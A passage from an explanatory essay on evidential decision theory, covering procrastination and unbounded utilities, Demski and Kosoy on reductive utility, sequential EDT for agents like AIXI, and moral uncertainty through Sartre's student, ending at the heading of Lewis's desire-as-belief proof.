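If she does nothing on day 1, she can rule out pressing on that day, which had credence 3/8. That leaves 3/8 for all later days and 1/4 for never, a total of 5/8. Dividing by 5/8 gives credence 3/5 that she will press later and 2/5 that she never will, so her prospects are now worth 6 − 4 = 2. After n idle days, her credence that she will ever press is 3/(3 + 2ⁿ).

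| Idle days so far | Credence that she will press | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3/5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/7 | about −1.4 |
| 3 | 3/11 | about −4.5 |
| 10 | 3/1027 | about −9.9 |

These values obey Jeffrey's equation. On day 1, she has credence 3/8 in pressing, which is worth 10, and credence 5/8 in not pressing, which is worth 2, so the weighted average is 5. Pressing is worth more than waiting, so she should press at once. The same is true if she has any doubt, however small, about whether she will press later.

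The desirabilities satisfy Bolker's continuity condition, although the utilities of single histories are discontinuous. As n grows, the proposition "she has not pressed by day n" approaches "she never presses", and its desirability approaches −10. A press on day 1,000 would still be worth 10, but her credence in it is too small to affect the average much.

She may still wait forever, because if she is certain that she will press eventually, waiting is also worth 10. The danger is greater when waiting brings a benefit. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent for whom a first press on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing is worth 0. Pressing is worth 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. Pressing a day later is always better, so no plan is best.

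Whether this agent ever presses the button depends on how confident she is that she will press it later. Suppose that on day t she thinks that if she waits, she will press either tomorrow or never. Waiting is better if her credence in pressing tomorrow is above 1 − 1/t², which is 0.99 on day 10 and 0.9999 on day 100. If she always sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that waiting means never pressing, she will press by day 101. But if her confidence grows fast enough, she will wait forever, and waiting will look correct to her every day.

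Demski accepts this consequence. Demski prefers to model belief with logical induction, a method of assigning credences to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It lets an agent revise her expectations in any way that does not make her too easy to exploit with bets, but it does not ensure that she is right about whether she will ever stop procrastinating. She can coherently believe that she will stop when in fact she won't. Demski thinks that people who built an agent like this would need a way to tell it to press the button now. Where no plan is best, Demski would settle for a limited loss. For example, an agent who presses on day 100 comes within 0.01 of a value that nobody can reach.

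### Finding minds in a physical description

The button is part of a wider argument against a view that Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and an agent's preferences come from a computable utility function on worlds. Demski admits that this combination may be a straw man, but thinks many people assume much of it.

If a world is a list of facts about particles, someone who cares about beauty and other people's experiences, rather than particles as such, needs a very complicated utility function. It has to determine from the position of every particle which particles make up a mind, whether that mind is suffering, and whether anything in the world is beautiful. If she values propositions instead, "the child is in pain" can have a desirability of its own. She infers both children and particles from experience, and neither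 has to be treated as more basic. Defining worlds by their particles also implies that someone who knew every physical fact could have no doubt left about what is good, unless the moral facts somehow followed from the physical ones.

Bolker's theorem already works without utilities for single worlds, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* allows an agent's utility function to be undefined for some propositions.

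### Kosoy's replies

In a review of Demski's essay, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that physical descriptions cause a problem, because an agent whose utility function takes the objects of one physical theory as input has to rebuild it when she adopts a better theory. But Kosoy thinks that Jeffrey and Bolker offer only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms her propositions and how observations change their desirabilities. It would also include proofs that the resulting theory gives useful advice.

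Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Researchers do not yet fully understand agents with computable ones, and discontinuous functions can leave an agent with no best plan. Valuing propositions also does not always make the calculation possible. Suppose a machine picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The agent can compute the probability of a press on any given day by running programs for that many steps. But the probability h that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. Leaving the button to the machine is worth 10h − 10(1 − h) = 20h − 10, so the agent cannot compute that value either. Demski would let the agent use an estimate and keep revising it, but Kosoy is not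 convinced that such estimates would be good enough.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether people have uncomputable preferences. One gave the example of preferring a universe in which nothing ever destroys all life, which no finite stretch of history can confirm. The same reader imagined a computer that pays out if a certain program halts. Another replied that the payment would be of little use to someone who died before the program halted. That reply applies to money, but a person can want life to continue after their own death. Computability therefore looks more like a condition that makes agents easier to study than a limit on what someone can reasonably want.

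Kosoy's remaining reply is that an agent can change her physical theory and keep her utility function. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel present a theory in which each hypothesis covers both physical states and computations, and different hypotheses can use different physical concepts. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical universe carries out. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates the idea with 7 × 9, which the universe computes if someone enters it into a working calculator or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

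Utility in this theory depends on which computations run and what their results are. A person's thinking counts as a computation, so someone who cares about that person can move from a theory of particles to a theory of fields without changing her utility function, provided that both theories imply the same thinking. According to a comment under the original post, the theory assumes that computations are the correct ontology and translates other ontologies into it, so this example does not show that computations are what people care about.

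The theory also gives the agent a set of probability distributions instead of one, and she judges each action by its lowest expected utility across the set. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy compares this to facing an adversary who picks the distribution. Suppose the agent with the button thinks only that the probability of her pressing later is between 0.4 and 0.9. Waiting is then worth −2 to her. An agent with a single credence of 0.65 would value it at 3.

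This caution caused trouble in the original version. The agent's set always included possibilities in which extra computations took place, up to every computation there is. Her worst case therefore contained any terrible experience whatever she did, so she had no reason to prevent one. This feature is called the monotonicity principle, and Kosoy later described its conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. Ogren proposes a revised bridge transform that removes the monotonicity restriction by starting from the possibilities with no more computation than the physical facts require.

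Demski has since conceded that the essay conflated several points, and that it supports an alternative to one view of utility but does not refute utility functions in general. Demski still thinks it is practical to describe agents as assigning expected values to everything without having a utility function. Kosoy suggests that a utility function could apply to people and other everyday objects, with physics only describing in more detail how those objects behave. Demski replies that people draw their values from several incompatible ways of describing the world, and may never finish reconciling them. Kosoy would treat that process as a change in a person's preferences over time, and would not expect a theory of rationality to predict it.

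### Choosing many times

EDT's formula covers a single choice, but the agent with the button chooses every day. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both EDT and CDT to repeated choices. At each step t, an agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which is whatever she observes next. Her history is the sequence of her actions and percepts so far. Each percept has a utility u(eₜ), and she wants to maximize the total utility of her percepts over a fixed lifetime of m steps.

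The fixed lifetime keeps the total finite and helps the agent stick to her plans. Suppose an agent always looks exactly ten days ahead and slightly prefers to press the button later. Every day she will plan to press it on the last of those ten days, so she will never press it. An agent with a lifetime of ten days will press it on day 10. Everitt and colleagues allow only time-consistent plans, meaning plans that the agent will still want to follow at each later step.

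Their agent's utility depends only on what she will observe. Such a utility function cannot express the preference of a parent who would die to save a child, because the parent will not be there to observe the result. Utility functions on worlds and desirabilities of propositions do not have this limitation.

The agent may also be in a hidden state that she cannot observe, such as an infection, which influences both her actions and her percepts. Her actions are then evidence about the hidden state. When she has several actions ahead of her, EDT can use this evidence in two ways. Let h be her history and let π be her policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The action-evidential value of her next action is

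V(h, aₜ) = Σ P(eₜ | h, aₜ) × [u(eₜ) + V(h, aₜ, eₜ)]

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts, and the last term is the value of continuing with π afterward. The policy-evidential value also conditions on what the policy prescribes for the rest of her life:

V(h, aₜ) = Σ P(eₜ | h, aₜ, π) × [u(eₜ) + V(h, aₜ, eₜ)]

The two extensions of EDT are the same when only one action remains. CDT has only one extension, because a causal agent does not treat her future actions as evidence about the hidden state.

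### A kitten and a doctor

Everitt and colleagues show the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 0.5 chance of being infected. She first decides whether to see a doctor. A visit cures any infection but lowers her utility by 4, and infected people are no more likely than others to go. If she doesn't go, she will meet a kitten with probability 1 if she is healthy and 0.2 if she is infected. Infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting it adds 1 to her utility, and being ill subtracts 10.

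If she stays away from the doctor, the probabilities are:

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| No kitten | 0.4 | 0 |
| Meets a kitten and pets it | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Meets a kitten and does not pet it | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The choice about the kitten comes last, so it is easiest to start there. If she pets it, her probability of infection is 0.08/0.18, or 4/9, and her prospects are worth about −3.4. If she doesn't, the probability is 0.02/0.42, or 1/21, and her prospects are worth about −0.5. So both kinds of evidential agent will leave the kitten alone.

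The action-evidential agent learns nothing about the parasite from her decision to stay away. She has a 0.4 chance of meeting no kitten and being ill, and a 0.6 chance of meeting a kitten. Staying away is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), which is about −4.3. Going to the doctor is worth −4, so she goes.

The policy-evidential agent also takes into account that she would not pet a kitten. People who would not pet one are mostly healthy, so she sees less need for a doctor. In the formal version, an agent who meets no kitten still makes a second choice, a meaningless "yes" or "no" with equal probabilities, and her policy is to choose "no". The probability of meeting no kitten and choosing "no" is 0.2, and the probability of meeting a kitten and not petting it is 0.42. Given her policy, her chance of meeting no kitten is therefore 0.2/0.62, or 10/31, instead of 0.4. Staying away from the doctor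 is worth −110/31, or about −3.5, and she does not go.

This result depends on the meaningless choice. If she were certain to choose "no" whenever she met no kitten, her chance of meeting no kitten given her policy would be 0.4/0.82. Staying away would then be worth about −5.1, and she would see the doctor instead. The formal definition conditions only on actions she takes, and most infected people never meet a kitten, so they have no behavior toward kittens to condition on. The informal argument is about what she would do if she met one. If 0.2 of infected people and 0.8 of healthy people are disposed to leave kittens alone, having that disposition lowers her probability of infection to 0.2. Staying away is then worth −2, and she can reach her conclusion without the meaningless choice.

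This is still a strange reason to avoid a doctor, because her resolution about a kitten she may never meet does nothing to cure her. Lewis's complaint about managing the news is therefore stronger here than in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent would pet the kitten, but would value staying away from the doctor at −4.4 and so would go.

A version of Newcomb's problem shows why the plans must be time consistent. The agent may look into the opaque box before she chooses, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Everitt and colleagues calculate these values:

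| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 |

To the policy-evidential agent, a plan to look and then take one box is strong evidence that the million is there. But once she had seen the million, she would abandon the plan, because taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000 and taking one is worth 1,000,000. She can foresee this, so she does not look. The action-evidential agent doesn't look either. Both resemble Wells's evidentialist, who paid to avoid seeing a light.

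*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the action-evidential version. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so an action can be evidence about what other agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against a copy of herself has a reason to cooperate if she treats her own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that such evidence can arise without a special assumption about copies, because their agents give more credence to simpler universes, and a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

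### Utility on whole histories

A sum of separate utilities for each percept leaves out anything that depends on how events are connected, such as whether someone who makes a promise on day 1 keeps it on day 50. Wyeth and Hutter remove this restriction by modifying AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers a vast range of possible environments, gives more credence to the simpler ones, and maximizes its total reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace total reward with any continuous utility function on whole histories, finite or infinite.

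They prove that continuity guarantees an optimal policy. An optimal policy can also exist without continuity. Demski's agent, for example, has discontinuous utilities, but pressing on day 1 is still optimal for it. Their theory excludes this agent's preferences, along with those of the agent for whom a later press is always better. They therefore adopt Kosoy's restriction in the dispute with Demski, but they allow many utility functions that are not sums of rewards.

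Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, in which case she needs a utility for each history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent could then consider every way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations and assume the worst one, much as Kosoy's agents do.

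The best action can depend on which of the two interpretations we use. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can repeatedly choose a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2. Each risky action has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before she receives the reward. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If an ending means death, with no further reward, always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so she should play safe.

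If an ending means ignorance of what comes next, she has to consider how the history might continue. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. A history in which predictions stop after t rewards has value 2 − 1/2ᵗ and probability 1/2ᵗ⁺¹. The expected value over all t is 4/3, so she should always take the risk.

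## Sartre's student: choosing when values conflict

Unlike the doctor with the kidney and the agent with the button, Sartre's student may not have had definite utilities. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre recalled a student who had asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to escape to England and join the Free French. But his mother lived alone with him, and he was her only comfort. He would certainly help her by staying, whereas if he left, he might get stuck in a camp in Spain or behind a desk in London and help nobody. Sartre answered, "You are free, therefore choose".

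The student's difficulty could have several sources. He may not know what would happen if he left. He may know that, but not know which moral view is right. Or he may know both and still find the choice hard, because neither option is better than the other and they are not equally good either.

### Not knowing what will happen

In *Ethics and the Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey applied decision theory to moral disagreement. People who agree on the value of every outcome can still disagree about what someone ought to do because they assign different probabilities. Suppose two of the student's friends agree that staying is worth 10, leaving and getting to fight is worth 30, and leaving in vain is worth −5. If p is the probability that he gets to fight, leaving is worth 30p − 5(1 − p), or 35p − 5, which is more than staying is worth when p is above 3/7. One friend thinks p is 0.3, values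 leaving at 5.5 and tells him to stay, while the other thinks p is 0.6, values leaving at 16 and tells him to go. Each may suspect the other of having the wrong priorities, but they could settle the disagreement by finding out how many volunteers had reached England.

People can also agree for different reasons. A third friend might value fighting at 100 but give the student only a 0.1 chance of getting to fight. Leaving is then worth 5.5 to this friend too.

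The student may have no reliable figure for p. Welch (2017) observes in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty* that this is normal in ethical decisions, and recommends a form of decision theory that needs only comparisons of plausibility. Here it is enough to compare p with 3/7. If the student is sure that p is higher, he can choose without knowing whether it is 0.5 or 0.9.

Carl Hempel titled his published comment on Jeffrey's paper *Coherence and Morality*. Coherent preferences need not be moral. All three friends are coherent, but so is a collaborator who gives the highest utility to a German victory. EDT can help show whether a moral disagreement comes from probabilities or utilities, but it cannot settle a disagreement about utilities.

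More facts might not settle all of the student's own doubts either. In Bradley's example, someone comparing a Porsche with a Ferrari may know every specification of both cars and still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety. Similarly, the student might know that he would reach England and fight usefully, and that his mother would never recover from his leaving, and still be unsure what to do.

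### Averaging over moral views

Sartre's student hesitated between a morality of personal devotion and one of wider scope. Suppose he has credence 0.6 in the first view, on which his mother comes first, and 0.4 in the second, on which his country does. Some philosophers propose that he treat this moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. For moral theories T₁, T₂ and so on, Hedden writes the proposal as

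IE(A) = Σ P(Tᵢ) × [Σ P(Oⱼ | A) × Vᵢ(Oⱼ)]

The sum in brackets is the action's expected moral value according to theory Tᵢ. The outer sum averages these values, weighting each theory by the agent's credence in it. If the student knows what will happen, each theory gives each option a single number:

| | Mother first (credence 0.6) | Country first (credence 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 6 |
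| Leave | 0 | x | 0.4x |

He should stay if x is below 15 and leave if it is above 15.

One argument for averaging is that the obvious other approach, following the view one finds most probable, ignores how much is at stake. Someone might be 51% confident that an act is slightly better than the alternative and 49% confident that it is monstrous. Following the more probable view would mean performing the act.

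MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, argues from a medical case. Susan has one dose of a drug and three patients with the same disease, a man called Greg and two chimpanzees. She can cure Greg, cure both chimpanzees, or split the dose, which would restore Greg to 99% of full health and each chimpanzee to 50%. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzees' health has no moral value and that it matters as much as Greg's. If a full cure is worth 100, her options have these values:

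| | Chimpanzees do not count | Chimpanzees count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the dose | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| Cure the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Splitting the dose is close to the best option on both views, though it is the best on neither. MacAskill thinks Susan would be reckless to do anything else. She can make the calculation because both views measure health on the same scale and differ only in whose health counts, whereas the student's two views share no such scale.

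### Why x has no agreed unit

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, and so are those of a moral theory's scale. A theory on which the student should leave might give staying 0 and leaving x, where x could be 10 or 100. With no other options to compare, both values of x describe the same theory. But if x is 10, he should stay, by 6 to 4, and if x is 100, he should leave, by 40 to 6.

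Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes this problem from a deeper one. Two theories may differ on what makes an act worth choosing, such as welfare or rights, and then it is unclear what a common unit would measure. Some theories assign no numbers to acts. The Ten Commandments forbid coveting and require people to keep the Sabbath, but they don't rank violations.

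The problem of scale remains even if the theories agree about what matters. Hedden considers someone who is certain that only happiness matters but unsure whether to maximize the total or the average. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from h to h/2. The total would rise by 6 billion × h, and the average would fall by h/2. If she uses these numbers without rescaling them, she should adopt the policy unless her credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion.

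She could multiply every value on the average view by 12 billion, which would give the two views equal stakes in this case. But if the policy raised the population to 48 billion, the total view would have three times as much at stake as the average view, and if it raised the population to 18 billion, half as much. Choosing the multiplier means choosing the population at which one view starts to outweigh the other, and neither view gives a reason to choose one population over another.

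The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same stakes in every decision. The student would then score the better option under each theory 1 and the other 0, so staying would be worth 0.6 and leaving 0.4. When two theories disagree about two options, this method always favors the option that is better under the more probable theory, so it loses the sensitivity to stakes that made averaging attractive. Andrew Sepielli suggested using other moral judgments to find a common unit. If an act deserves the same blame under two theories, perhaps it is equally bad under both. Hedden replies that a theory might imply that nobody deserves blame, on the grounds that nobody has free will, and still imply that some acts are terrible.

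Hänni and Popper (2023) use Harsanyi's theorem to show that in a single decision, any rational procedure for moral uncertainty makes the same choices as one that maximizes a weighted sum of the theories' values. This makes the missing unit harder to avoid, because the theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling the unit of the country-first view affects the student's choice in the same way as doubling the weight he gives that view.

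A view with a large enough unit can outweigh all the others, which Makins calls swamping. If x is a million, the student should leave even if his credence in the country-first view is only 0.0001, because leaving is then worth 100 and staying about 10. In a milder example from Makins, a lottery winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, on which a gift to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and a gift to family 10. The other 0.6 goes to a view that favors family, on which the charity gift is worth 40 and the family gift 60. The charity gift has an expected value of 424 and the family gift 40, and the charity gift would still have the higher expected value if the winner's credence in the impartial view were 0.02.

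### Asking what he would want

Makins traces these problems to a single mistake. Decision theory normally uses an agent's own preferences, but the formula for averaging over theories takes its values directly from the theories. Makins would instead ask the student how much he would want each option on the supposition that a given theory was true:

ED(A) = Σ d(A | Tᵢ) × P(Tᵢ)

Here d(A | Tᵢ) is the strength of that desire. The formula is Jeffrey's equation with moral theories as the possible cases if d is the desirability of taking the option while the theory is true, and if the choice is not evidence for any of the theories.

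The unit is now the strength of the student's own desires. Suppose he would want to stay with strength 10 if his mother came first, and to leave with strength 12 if his country came first, and that in each case his desire for the other option would be 0. If he gives these views probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, staying is worth 6 and leaving 4.8. He can also include theories that don't assign numerical values, since he can ask how much he would want to tell a friend a comforting lie if lying were always wrong. A theory with enormous stakes overwhelms the others only if he would have an enormous desire to follow it.

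Bradley objects to comparing desires across suppositions. On his view, a supposition is a standpoint from which to compare options, so it makes sense to compare options only within a single supposition. Makins replies that people easily make comparisons across suppositions. Someone can want to go to the beach if it is sunny much more than if it rains. We also compare beliefs across suppositions, for example when we ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

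A bigger worry is that the student went to Sartre to find out what he ought to do, whereas Makins's formula picks out the option that best serves his desires. Suppose he is afraid of being shot, and would hardly want to leave even if he were certain that his country came first. His value for x is then 1, so by the formula he should stay. Makins accepts this because he thinks such a student is choosing sensible means to what he wants, even if he may deserve moral criticism. But the student's reluctance to leave does not seem relevant to what he ought to do.

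### Whether moral doubt should count at all

Some philosophers reject the whole project. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) compares two people. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and finds an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha is almost certain that eating steak is morally permissible. Weatherson thinks that Carla must not use the bottle, but that Martha's doubt gives her no reason to avoid the steak.

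His first argument is against the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha accepts this principle and knows that eating steak might be wrong and eating tofu is not. She can infer that eating steak is wrong, so she can't also be almost certain that it is permissible. Anyone who accepts the principle and knows what she believes must be certain either that eating steak is wrong or that it is permissible, which is absurd for such a hard question. Other principles avoid this result, for example by calling the risky choice irrational instead of wrong.

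Weatherson objects more generally that someone who gives up steak only to avoid a risk of wrongdoing is motivated by concern for morality in the abstract, which the philosopher Michael Smith calls moral fetishism. Similarly, a student who left because leaving had the higher expected moral value would not be acting out of love for France. Hedden also suspects that no important sense of "ought" depends on uncertainty about basic moral facts.

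A defender of averaging can reply that the student may love both his mother and his country and still wonder how much he owes each. MacAskill also gives a case in which ignoring such doubt seems perverse. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter, but it might. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so it seems clear that she should order it.

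Unlike Martha and Jane, the student has no option that is safe on every view he takes seriously, so he cannot avoid moral risk. If his doubts should not affect his choice, he should do whatever is in fact right, but he has no way of knowing what that is.

### A small improvement

The student may have no existing preference to discover. Bradley considers someone deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing, and doubts that such a person already prefers one. Whichever they choose will shape their tastes. Sartre's student had thought of following his stronger feeling, but Sartre made a similar point, that he could find out how strongly he loved his mother only by staying with her.

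Even if neither of his options is better than the other, they do not seem to be equally good. Suppose that if he stayed, he and his mother would also receive a little extra coal. Staying with the coal is better than staying without it, so if staying and leaving were equally good, staying with the coal would be better than leaving. But it does not seem to be better. Boot calls this the small improvement argument.

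A single utility function cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If staying and leaving both have utility 10, the coal makes staying better than leaving, however little utility it adds.

Some philosophers call such options incommensurable. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, use the word for options that people can rank but not measure. For example, someone may know that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without being able to say how much better. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang defends a fourth relation, being "on a par", for options that are each better in some respects when neither is obviously better overall.

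Alternatively, one option may be better although the student cannot tell which, or, as Broome has argued, "better" may be too vague for the question to have a definite answer. The argument also assumes that anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other. Someone who is sure that all options are comparable could reject that assumption instead. In any event, *Small amendment arguments* shows in a more general analysis that small improvement cases need not make rational choice impossible.

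### More than one utility function

A natural way to represent the student's preferences is to use several utility functions at once. Suppose there are two:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, with extra coal | 11 | 1 |
| Stay | 10 | 0 |
| Leave | 5 | 12 |

He prefers one option to another only if both functions rank it higher. He therefore prefers staying with the coal to staying without it, but has no preference between leaving and either way of staying. Bolker's theorem requires a complete ranking, and each function corresponds to one way of completing his ranking.

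This differs from moral uncertainty because neither function is a guess about what is really good, so he has no credences in them. If he had credence 0.6 in the first function and 0.4 in the second, he could average them. Staying would then be worth 6, staying with the coal 7 and leaving 7.8, so he should leave. Levi, who developed this approach to conflicting values in *Hard Choices* (1986), drew the same distinction for sets of probability functions. One can treat a set as a list of hypotheses about a single function hidden in the agent's mind, or hold that the agent may use any function in the set and that none is the true one.

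Bradley applies the idea to belief and desire together. *Revising incomplete attitudes* represents an agent with unsettled opinions by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a desirability function. *Imprecise Probabilities* credits him with the image of a group of avatars. If every avatar ranks leaving above staying, so does the agent. If they disagree, the agent has no settled view. This lets Bradley distinguish making up one's mind from changing it. A student who decides that his mother comes first drops the desirability function that ranks leaving higher, although he has learned nothing new and given up no earlier preference. According to *Imprecise Bayesianism*, Bradley (2017) still aims for a theory of full rationality, but for people who don't have definite attitudes about everything.

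The student needs a rule for choosing with a set of utility functions. Levi's rule permits any option that is best according to at least one function in the set. He may therefore leave, or accept the coal and stay, but he may not turn down the coal and stay. A weaker rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better according to every function.

The two rules can give different results for compromises. Suppose the coal is no longer available, but the student could work for the Resistance near home, and both functions assign this compromise a value of 6. The first function ranks it above leaving and the second ranks it above staying, so the weaker rule permits it. Levi's rule does not, because staying is best under the first function and leaving is best under the second. Levi also counted weighted averages of the functions as permissible, but the compromise is not best under any of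 them. If both functions assigned it 8, an average with weight 0.7 on the first function would value staying at 7, leaving at 7.1 and the compromise at 8, so Levi's rule would permit it. When his rule permits more than one option, Levi allowed the agent to apply a further test, such as avoiding the worst outcome.

### Permitted choices that end worse

Suppose the student has arranged to stay with the extra coal. He then gets the chance to leave and takes it, which is permissible because the second function ranks leaving higher. Before he reaches the coast, he gets the chance to go home, but somebody else now has the coal. Going home is also permissible, because the first function ranks staying above leaving. If he does, he ends up staying without the coal, which is worse than his starting point according to both functions.

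He can avoid this by remembering the options he has turned down and refusing any option that is worse than one of them according to both functions. He will then not go home without the coal. But his choice now depends on his past, since a student who had never had the coal could go home from the same place.

Someone who keeps whatever he has unless he prefers the alternative faces a subtler problem. Suppose a coin toss will assign the student either to stay, with the option of leaving with better boots, or to leave, with the option of staying with extra coal. Better boots add 1 to leaving in both functions. In either case he has no preference between what he has and what he is offered, so he never switches. If he planned in advance to switch in both cases, he would still have an even chance of staying or leaving, but always with the extra coal or better boots, and his expected utility would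 be 1 higher under both functions.

In *Why Not Subagents*, John argues from the possibility of such gains that incomplete preferences lead to a dominated strategy, a plan that is worse than another by the agent's own standards. The agent could do better by committing in advance to more complete preferences. This is a good argument for choosing plans as a whole, but a weaker argument that the student must rank staying against leaving, because he can adopt the better plan without deciding whether staying or leaving is better when there are no boots or coal. He also faces his choice only once.

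*Share the Sugar* (2024) gives a different argument against gaps in the ranking of lives, based on two principles. Under Negative Dominance, one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Under Personal Good, a gamble is better overall if it is better for the people it affects.

Personal Good and Negative Dominance can conflict. Suppose an official decides the fates of two students like Sartre's. Under one plan, a coin toss determines whether both stay or both leave, and each gets a small bonus. Under the other, the coin toss determines which one stays and which one leaves, and neither gets a bonus. Each student has an even chance of either life under both plans, so the bonus plan is better for both of them. Now compare the outcome of the bonus plan in which both stay with the outcome of the other plan in which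 only the first student stays. With the bonus plan, the first student has the same life plus a bonus, while the second has a different life that is neither better nor worse. If such differences prevent either outcome from being better overall, no outcome of the bonus plan is better than any outcome of the other plan. Personal Good then implies that the bonus plan is better, but Negative Dominance implies that it is not.

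Someone who accepts sets of utilities can reject Negative Dominance. If the official adds up the students' utilities, the plan with the bonus has the higher expected total according to every function in the set. But the principle is hard to give up, because it is strange for one gamble to be better than another when none of its possible results is better than any of the other's.

### Regret after the best choice

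Suppose the student settles all his doubts, values staying at 10 and leaving at 8, and stays. He may still feel that he has failed his country. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that such regret can be reasonable even for someone who acted for the best. Deciding to act on one of two conflicting obligations does not make the other disappear, whereas finding out that one of two conflicting beliefs is false gives us a reason to drop it.

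The numbers 10 and 8 do not capture this difference. Someone who takes £10 instead of £8 has nothing to regret, because £10 buys everything £8 would have bought. But if the student stays with his mother, he gives up something that her company does not replace. The same two utilities can represent both choices because they measure how good each option is overall, not what the chooser gives up.

A defender of EDT could include the regret in the outcome. If the guilt of staying is worth −1, staying is worth 9 and he should still stay. But suppose he refused to take a pill that would remove the guilt, because he thought he ought to feel it. Then the unpleasant feeling is not what troubles him. The defender could also count the broken duty itself as part of the outcome, as consequentializers do. Staying might be worth 14 for his mother's sake and −4 for the duty he breaks. The description of the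 outcome then includes the conflict, although the formula uses only the total.

Regret alone does not show that he lacks a utility function, because he could feel it whatever made the choice hard. If he left and spent the war in a Spanish camp, he might regret his bad luck. If he was unsure which moral view was right, he might fear that he had followed the wrong one. If neither option was better, he might mourn the life he had equally good grounds to choose. EDT can also represent much of what he might owe others afterward. For example, if he stays, he may come to think he should hide volunteers on their way to England, and this act can have a high desirability of its own.

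The formula cannot express the idea that he would do wrong whichever option he chose. If he has finitely many options, each with a definite value, at least one has the highest value. If he ought to choose an option with the highest value, he can always act without doing wrong. In a moral dilemma in the strict sense, he would be obliged both to stay and to leave. Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist. Someone who accepts them can still use EDT to find the best option, but needs a separate account of wrongness. On that account, staying could be the best thing the student can do and still wrong the people who must fight without him.

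## Desire as belief: when the agent does not know what is good

Sartre's student divided his credence between moral views, and to average over them he needed a value for each option under each view. There may be a simpler way to treat moral doubt. If "it would be good for me to stay" is true or false, it is a proposition, and he can have a credence in it as he can in any other. Perhaps he should want to stay exactly as much as he believes that staying would be good. His desirabilities would then follow from his beliefs about what is good, and EDT would need only his credences as input, instead of both credences and desirabilities.

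Lewis formulated this idea in 1988 in order to refute it, and returned to it in 1996. He called it the desire-as-belief thesis:

V(A) = P(A is good)

The simplest version assumes that everything is either good or bad, with all good things equally good and all bad things equally bad. Something certainly good has desirability 1, and something certainly bad has desirability 0. If the student is 0.7 confident that staying would be good, "I stay" has desirability 0.7 for him.

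Lewis was defending a view, which goes back to David Hume, that believing something is good never requires a person to desire it. His opponents hold that anyone who believes it would be good to help an old lady across the street must want to help her. But *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) argues that Hume's followers also have reason to care whether the thesis holds. "Good" can also mean "what would satisfy my desires", and many of them would agree that a rational person wants things to the degree that she expects them to satisfy her. If Lewis is right, no rational agent can reliably keep her desires matched to her beliefs about what is good, whatever "good" means.

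### Lewis's proof

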